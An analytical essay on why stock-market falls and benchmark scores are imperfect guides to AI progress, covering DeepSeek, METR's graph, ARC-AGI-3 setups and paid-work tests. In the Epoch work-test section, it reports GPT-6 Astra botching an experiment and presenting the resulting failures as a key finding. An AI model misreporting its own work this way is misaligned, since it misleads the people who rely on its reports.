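On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download for free. On January 27, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

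Investors were reacting mainly to cost. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of its earlier model V3 cost about $5.6 million, excluding previous research and experiments. According to NDTV, Amodei had said that a leading model would cost about $100 million to train in 2024. If a small budget was enough to train a leading model, AI companies might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

Very little of this information was new on the day share prices fell. DeepSeek had released V3 a month earlier and R1 a week earlier. But public attention had grown over the weekend, as its app climbed to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

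The market fell because a capable model had turned out to be cheaper than expected, so the fall reflected progress in AI rather than failure. The best score on Epoch's index rose 12.4 points over the following year, from o1's 142.7 on the day of the fall to 155.1.

Others took the episode to mean that China had caught up. R1 did come close, scoring 139.7, three points behind o1, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. But DeepSeek later fell further behind. When it released V4-Pro in April 2026, it trailed the best model by 12.5 points, and a new version in August cut the gap to 7.3. These differences are too large for measurement error to explain the overall pattern.

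Investors were right that AI was becoming cheaper and that competition would be fierce. Their conclusion that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips was doubtful. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued at the time that people would use much more AI as it became cheaper, so total demand could rise. By July 2025 Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion.

### What a share price responds to

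A share is a claim on a company's future profits. In the simplest model, with profits that grow at a constant rate, a company's value is

$$\text{value} = \frac{s \times M}{r - g}$$

Here $M$ is next year's total profit in the market, $s$ is the company's share of it, $r$ is the yearly return that investors require and $g$ is the yearly growth they expect. Investors require a higher return when interest rates rise or the company seems riskier. Capability is not in the formula, so it can affect the price only through these four terms. The table uses invented numbers.

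| Situation | Market profit | Company's share | Required return | Expected growth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10bn | 80% | 9% | 5% | $200bn |
| Better AI enlarges the market, but rivals take customers | $12bn | 60% | 9% | 5% | $180bn |
| Interest rates rise | $10bn | 80% | 10% | 5% | $160bn |
| Investors expect slower growth | $10bn | 80% | 9% | 4% | $160bn |

In the second row, AI improves and the industry as a whole earns more, but the company loses a tenth of its value. The last two rows show why a price fall is hard to interpret, since a rise in interest rates unrelated to AI lowers the price by the same amount as lower expectations for AI profits.

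Falls in share prices usually have several causes. In early August 2024, the seven largest US technology companies lost a combined $800 billion in value. Meadway (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Actually That Amazing*, blamed both panic about a US recession and a growing sense that companies had overhyped AI. Press coverage of AI also became harsher around the same time, as in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024). But fear of a recession can lower the share price of almost any company.

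Financing can also move a share price by itself. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by more than 25% in one week in August 2025. The company had told investors that its spending would grow much faster than its revenue, and early shareholders were about to be free to sell. In a column, Lee linked the fall to the poor reception of GPT-5 and asked whether an "AI winter", a long period of disappointment, had begun. But Lee also noted in Advisor Perspectives that Microsoft and Nvidia had held up. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so no share price directly reflected what investors thought of GPT-5.

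The table below compares the four episodes with what happened on Epoch's index over the following year.

| Episode | Best score then | Best score a year later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024: Gartner's trough and the share sell-off | 130.0 | 150.0 | 20.0 |
| November 2024: reports of a scaling wall | 136.6 | 150.3 | 13.7 |
| January 2025: the DeepSeek fall | 142.7 | 155.1 | 12.4 |
| August 2025: talk of an AI winter | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 |

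The years overlap, so these are not four independent tests. The first gain is unusually large because it includes the arrival of reasoning models, but even the smallest gain is about twice the typical yearly gain for models without reasoning training.

A share bubble can burst even when the technology behind it succeeds. The Economist notes that railway shares crashed in 19th-century Britain after a mania, but the railway companies used the money they had raised to connect the country.

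A crash could still slow AI progress afterward. Developers pay for chips and power partly with investors' money, and if they lost that funding, they would have to train smaller models or train them less often. The fall in share prices would then have helped cause the slowdown, even if progress had been healthy on the day of the crash.

### When the news was early

The November 2024 reporting also contained one of the best early signals of faster progress. Hu and Tong reported that researchers were turning to *test-time compute*, which lets a model use more computing power while answering a hard question. A dozen scientists, researchers and investors told them that such techniques could reshape competition between AI companies. Five people said that Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were already working on their own versions.

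This was how reasoning models worked, and they went on to improve more than twice as fast as other models on Epoch's scale. The index could not have shown this at the time, because only two reasoning models had come out. Epoch AI published its report on the acceleration in April 2026, 17 months after the Reuters story. Measuring a trend takes years of scores, while a reporter can learn what laboratories are about to do from a few well-placed people. But the Reuters story also reported a plateau, and readers had no easy way to know which half of the story would matter more.

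It is less clear that markets anticipated the progress in AI. Nvidia passed Apple to become the world's most valuable company in October 2024, shortly before a year of rapid progress. Investors had correctly expected enormous spending on AI chips, but Nvidia would have earned the same money from those chips if its customers' models had been disappointing. Hu and Tong also pointed out that test-time compute might expose Nvidia to more competition, so an advance in AI could have pushed its share price up or down.

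The mathematical results of 2026 are a stronger case. A proof of a famous conjecture makes good news because it is a new result with a date, and experts or a computer can check it. Some of this news, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, was also about unreleased models that the public index did not cover.

Headlines about individual AI proofs have the same weakness as viral clips, because few people hear about the problems AI failed to solve. Measuring progress through proofs would require choosing a list of open problems in advance and counting how many AI solves each year.

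Proofs are also better evidence of how capable AI has become at mathematics than of how fast it is improving. AI can fail at problems of similar difficulty for years, then solve them all within a short time once it is capable enough. A run of famous proofs could therefore come from steady progress, or from laboratories choosing to try their best models on famous problems.

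## Where capability tests mislead too

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon are also proxies. They measure how models do on tests, but people treat the results as a guide to what AI can do in general. Benchmarks tend to overstate how capable AI is at real work, because a program can grade most of the tasks, developers can train models for them, scores depend on the test setup, and published figures usually show a model at its best. Benchmarks may also overstate how fast AI is improving. But scores on tests built from paid work have risen quickly too, so these problems do not show that progress has stalled.

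### Tasks that need judgment

Tasks that a program can check are the easiest to build benchmarks from and the best suited to reinforcement learning, so a model's scores could rise quickly while its judgment barely improved. According to the MIT Technology Review article of November 20, 2026, which Newsroom America summarizes, the central question about METR's results is whether progress on these tasks carries over to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

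METR tested judgment directly in its November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models also rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

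Models seem to be getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar means competent work rather than a design METR would want to run. Two verbal ratings a year apart show a direction but aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

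The evidence on individual models is also strongest for verifiable tasks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks, mainly because Mythos did well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks, only some of which called for judgment.

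"Verifiable" may be too simple a description of what AI is good at. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's older tasks on various properties, then checked which properties correlated with difficulty for AI. The results made the author doubt that any simple, measurable property explains where AI is strong. But a program could grade all of those tasks, so the analysis could not compare verifiable work with unverifiable work.

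### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on the work its own staff do. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task he gave it. Epoch then built a larger collection of its regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Its staff grade the results against a rubric of the requirements they would apply to a human colleague. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

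In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models may be meeting the easier requirements, so this score does not mean that AI is two thirds of the way to doing the work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set the output limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from and still produced a cluttered chart. Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

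Hong reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but their scores were 17 points apart when they were tested on Epoch's own work. The index evidently doesn't capture something that matters in office work. If the October and November rounds are comparable, progress between them was just as uneven, since Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points and OpenAI's did not rise.

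An overall index score can hide large differences even between benchmark subjects. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, a 6-point gap equal to about five months of progress at the frontier's usual rate.

Epoch's work test can also hide progress. Fable 5.1 became good enough at one basic charting task that Epoch removed the task from the test and partly automated it. Suppose a model scores 65% on each of five tasks and 100% on a sixth. Its average is 71%, but that falls to 65% when the testers drop the task it has mastered.

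### Training for the test

Developers know which benchmarks the public watches, and a small test is easy to train for. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, points out that METR's suite then had only 14 tasks of the lengths that mattered most for the leading models. Getting one or two more of them right would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. Many of the tasks involved cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, so a company could collect similar problems and train on them. The post shows that this would be easy, but it doesn't show that anyone did it.

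Models do better on MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, than one would expect from METR's time horizons. METR has suggested that this is because the tasks have precise specifications, or because companies already train models on similar ones.

METR's and Epoch's measures both rely heavily on coding and mathematics, so this kind of training could make them accelerate together while other abilities improved at their old pace.

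### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

A score depends on both the model and its setup, which includes the instructions, the tools, the software that passes information to the model and the time it has to think. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive environments. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

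Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports elsewhere. Someone who saw only 100% for OpenAI and 79% for Anthropic would conclude that OpenAI's model was far ahead, but under equal conditions it was almost 9 points behind.

The difference between setups can be as large as a year of progress. On the logistic curve behind Epoch's index, with a slope of 0.2 and a perfect score counted as 99%, moving from 70.3% to 100% is worth

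$$\frac{1}{0.2}\left(\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}-\ln\frac{0.703}{0.297}\right) \approx 19 \text{ points,}$$

or 16 months at the frontier's usual rate. The slope is only an illustration, and ARC-AGI-3's true slope could be quite different.

Using an adapted setup is legitimate, since companies that use AI also build software around a model to get the most out of it. The 100% score may therefore be a fair description of what OpenAI's model can achieve with help. But measuring the rate of progress requires using the same setup at both dates, which the standard ARC-AGI-3 scores do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the best models scored under 1%. The best standard score rose by about 78 points over the next eight months.

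### Best performance and reliable performance

Benchmarks usually show more about what a model can do than about what it can do reliably. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* to test reliability. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and each came from a question that some model had gotten wrong.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance without showing how poorly it can perform.

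A model can show a drop of that size without being unusually erratic. If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get five answers in a row right with probability $0.97^5 \approx 0.86$. That makes 97% a poor success rate for anything that has to work every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Because the questions come from earlier failures, the exam does not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

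METR's data suggest that many failures are predictable. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed, according to Fithian and coauthor Drew Nguyen. If each attempt had been an independent draw from the standard curve, the figure would have been about 60%. Trying again therefore often doesn't help, but a regular user can learn which tasks to give the model.

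Very high reliability is almost impossible to measure with current tests. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. The whole suite in Fithian and Nguyen's analysis has 228 tasks. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

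### Misreadings of METR's graph

People have used METR's graph to support claims it was not designed to test. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who take it as proof that general intelligence is close, safety campaigners who take it as a sign of coming disaster, and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The graph measures neither how many jobs AI can replace nor how likely an AI takeover is. MIT Technology Review has called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph".

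Readers often take each dot as an exact figure. METR's David Rein warned against this after the very uncertain estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," Rein wrote, as quoted by Understanding AI.

Another misreading is to extend the trend line and conclude that AI will soon do a year of someone's job. METR warns that its tasks involve no teamwork. It also warns that they do not come from a clearly defined population, so reasonable people could build different sets of longer tasks and get quite different trends.

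The human side of the comparison has weaknesses too. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls the tasks contrived and the human sample very small and biased toward METR's own peers. These are fair criticisms of the level of METR's time horizons, but not all the errors make AI look more capable. METR averages the times of only the people who finished a task, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

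The choice of tasks can change the apparent rate of progress as well as the apparent level of capability. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to GPT-4's grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4, although none of these models had changed. The new doubling time was still within the old margin of error, but the two suites share many tasks, so this is a weaker check than a completely new suite would be.

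Fithian and Nguyen raise a different problem. They found that difficulty rises unusually little between tasks that take people 3 minutes and tasks that take 30. Their curve, which lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time, predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's approach did on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era.

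This casts more doubt on METR's units than on its trend. Fithian and Nguyen also estimated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't involve time. After they rescaled it to fit METR's, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore work better as a chart of ability than as a chart of hours. Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising evenly on tasks longer than METR's.

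Human time may not work at all as a unit for measuring AI ability on some kinds of work. METR found that it was only weakly related to AI success on questions about videos, and other researchers found the same for a broad range of job tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one based on a different assumption, using a set of mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar length. But those lengths depended on the choice of human baseline and puzzles, so a horizon of a week on one set of tasks is little help in predicting the horizon on another.

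Better measurement will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of METR's November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Progress on paid work

A better test of whether benchmark gains are real is to give AI work that somebody has paid for. The Remote Labor Index does this with 240 freelance projects from 23 fields. It counts a project as a success only if the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for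 both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, going from 2.5% to 41.3% would be a rise from 6 successes to about 99 in thirteen months.

The day before, on November 8, a reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues still cited the old figure of 2.5% as the best agent's score and as evidence that AI was far from ready for real work. According to the comment, the work was below professional standard in 45.6% of the early failures and incomplete or malformed in another 35.7%.

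The index may exaggerate how sudden the improvement was. A project that nearly meets the standard counts the same as a hopeless one, so a model could improve a great deal before its score moved. Many projects could then meet the standard at about the same time. Freelance projects with fixed briefs are also more clearly defined than most jobs. Even so, customers care whether the finished work is acceptable, and AI now produces acceptable work far more often than it did a year ago.

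OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar change. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the share of tasks agents completed, among those that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, this corresponds to the time horizon doubling slightly faster than once every four months, which is close to METR's own trend. Success could easily fall more or less steeply in real research, and employees may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

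Naam draws the opposite lesson from OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google. At 80% success, the time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, and horizons doubled every four months, AI would reach a given horizon on real research about 20 months after reaching it on benchmarks, but would improve at the same rate on both. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, AI is improving at real work more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle this, especially when the company's figures for March to October, measured at a different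 success rate, suggest the opposite.

### Which public doubts hold up

Good evidence supports people who won't trust a chatbot with something important unless they can check the answer. It also supports people who doubt that AI can decide which question is worth asking or recognize when its own work is poor. METR and Epoch found leading models weakest at these abilities, and neither a high index score nor a long time horizon rules out such failures.

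Most Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI had little effect on their lives were probably right. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic impact has lagged because work that is 65% acceptable still needs someone to find and fix the rest. A model can improve from 20% to 80% of what an employer requires without replacing any part of the job, then take over a whole task after one more small improvement.

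None of these results supports the belief that progress has stopped. Naam, a sharp critic of the forecasts, calls AI's real-world capabilities impressive and argues only that they are far behind what the charts imply. A stall would also be easy to see on the Remote Labor Index, because the best model still fails almost six projects in ten, which leaves plenty of room to improve.
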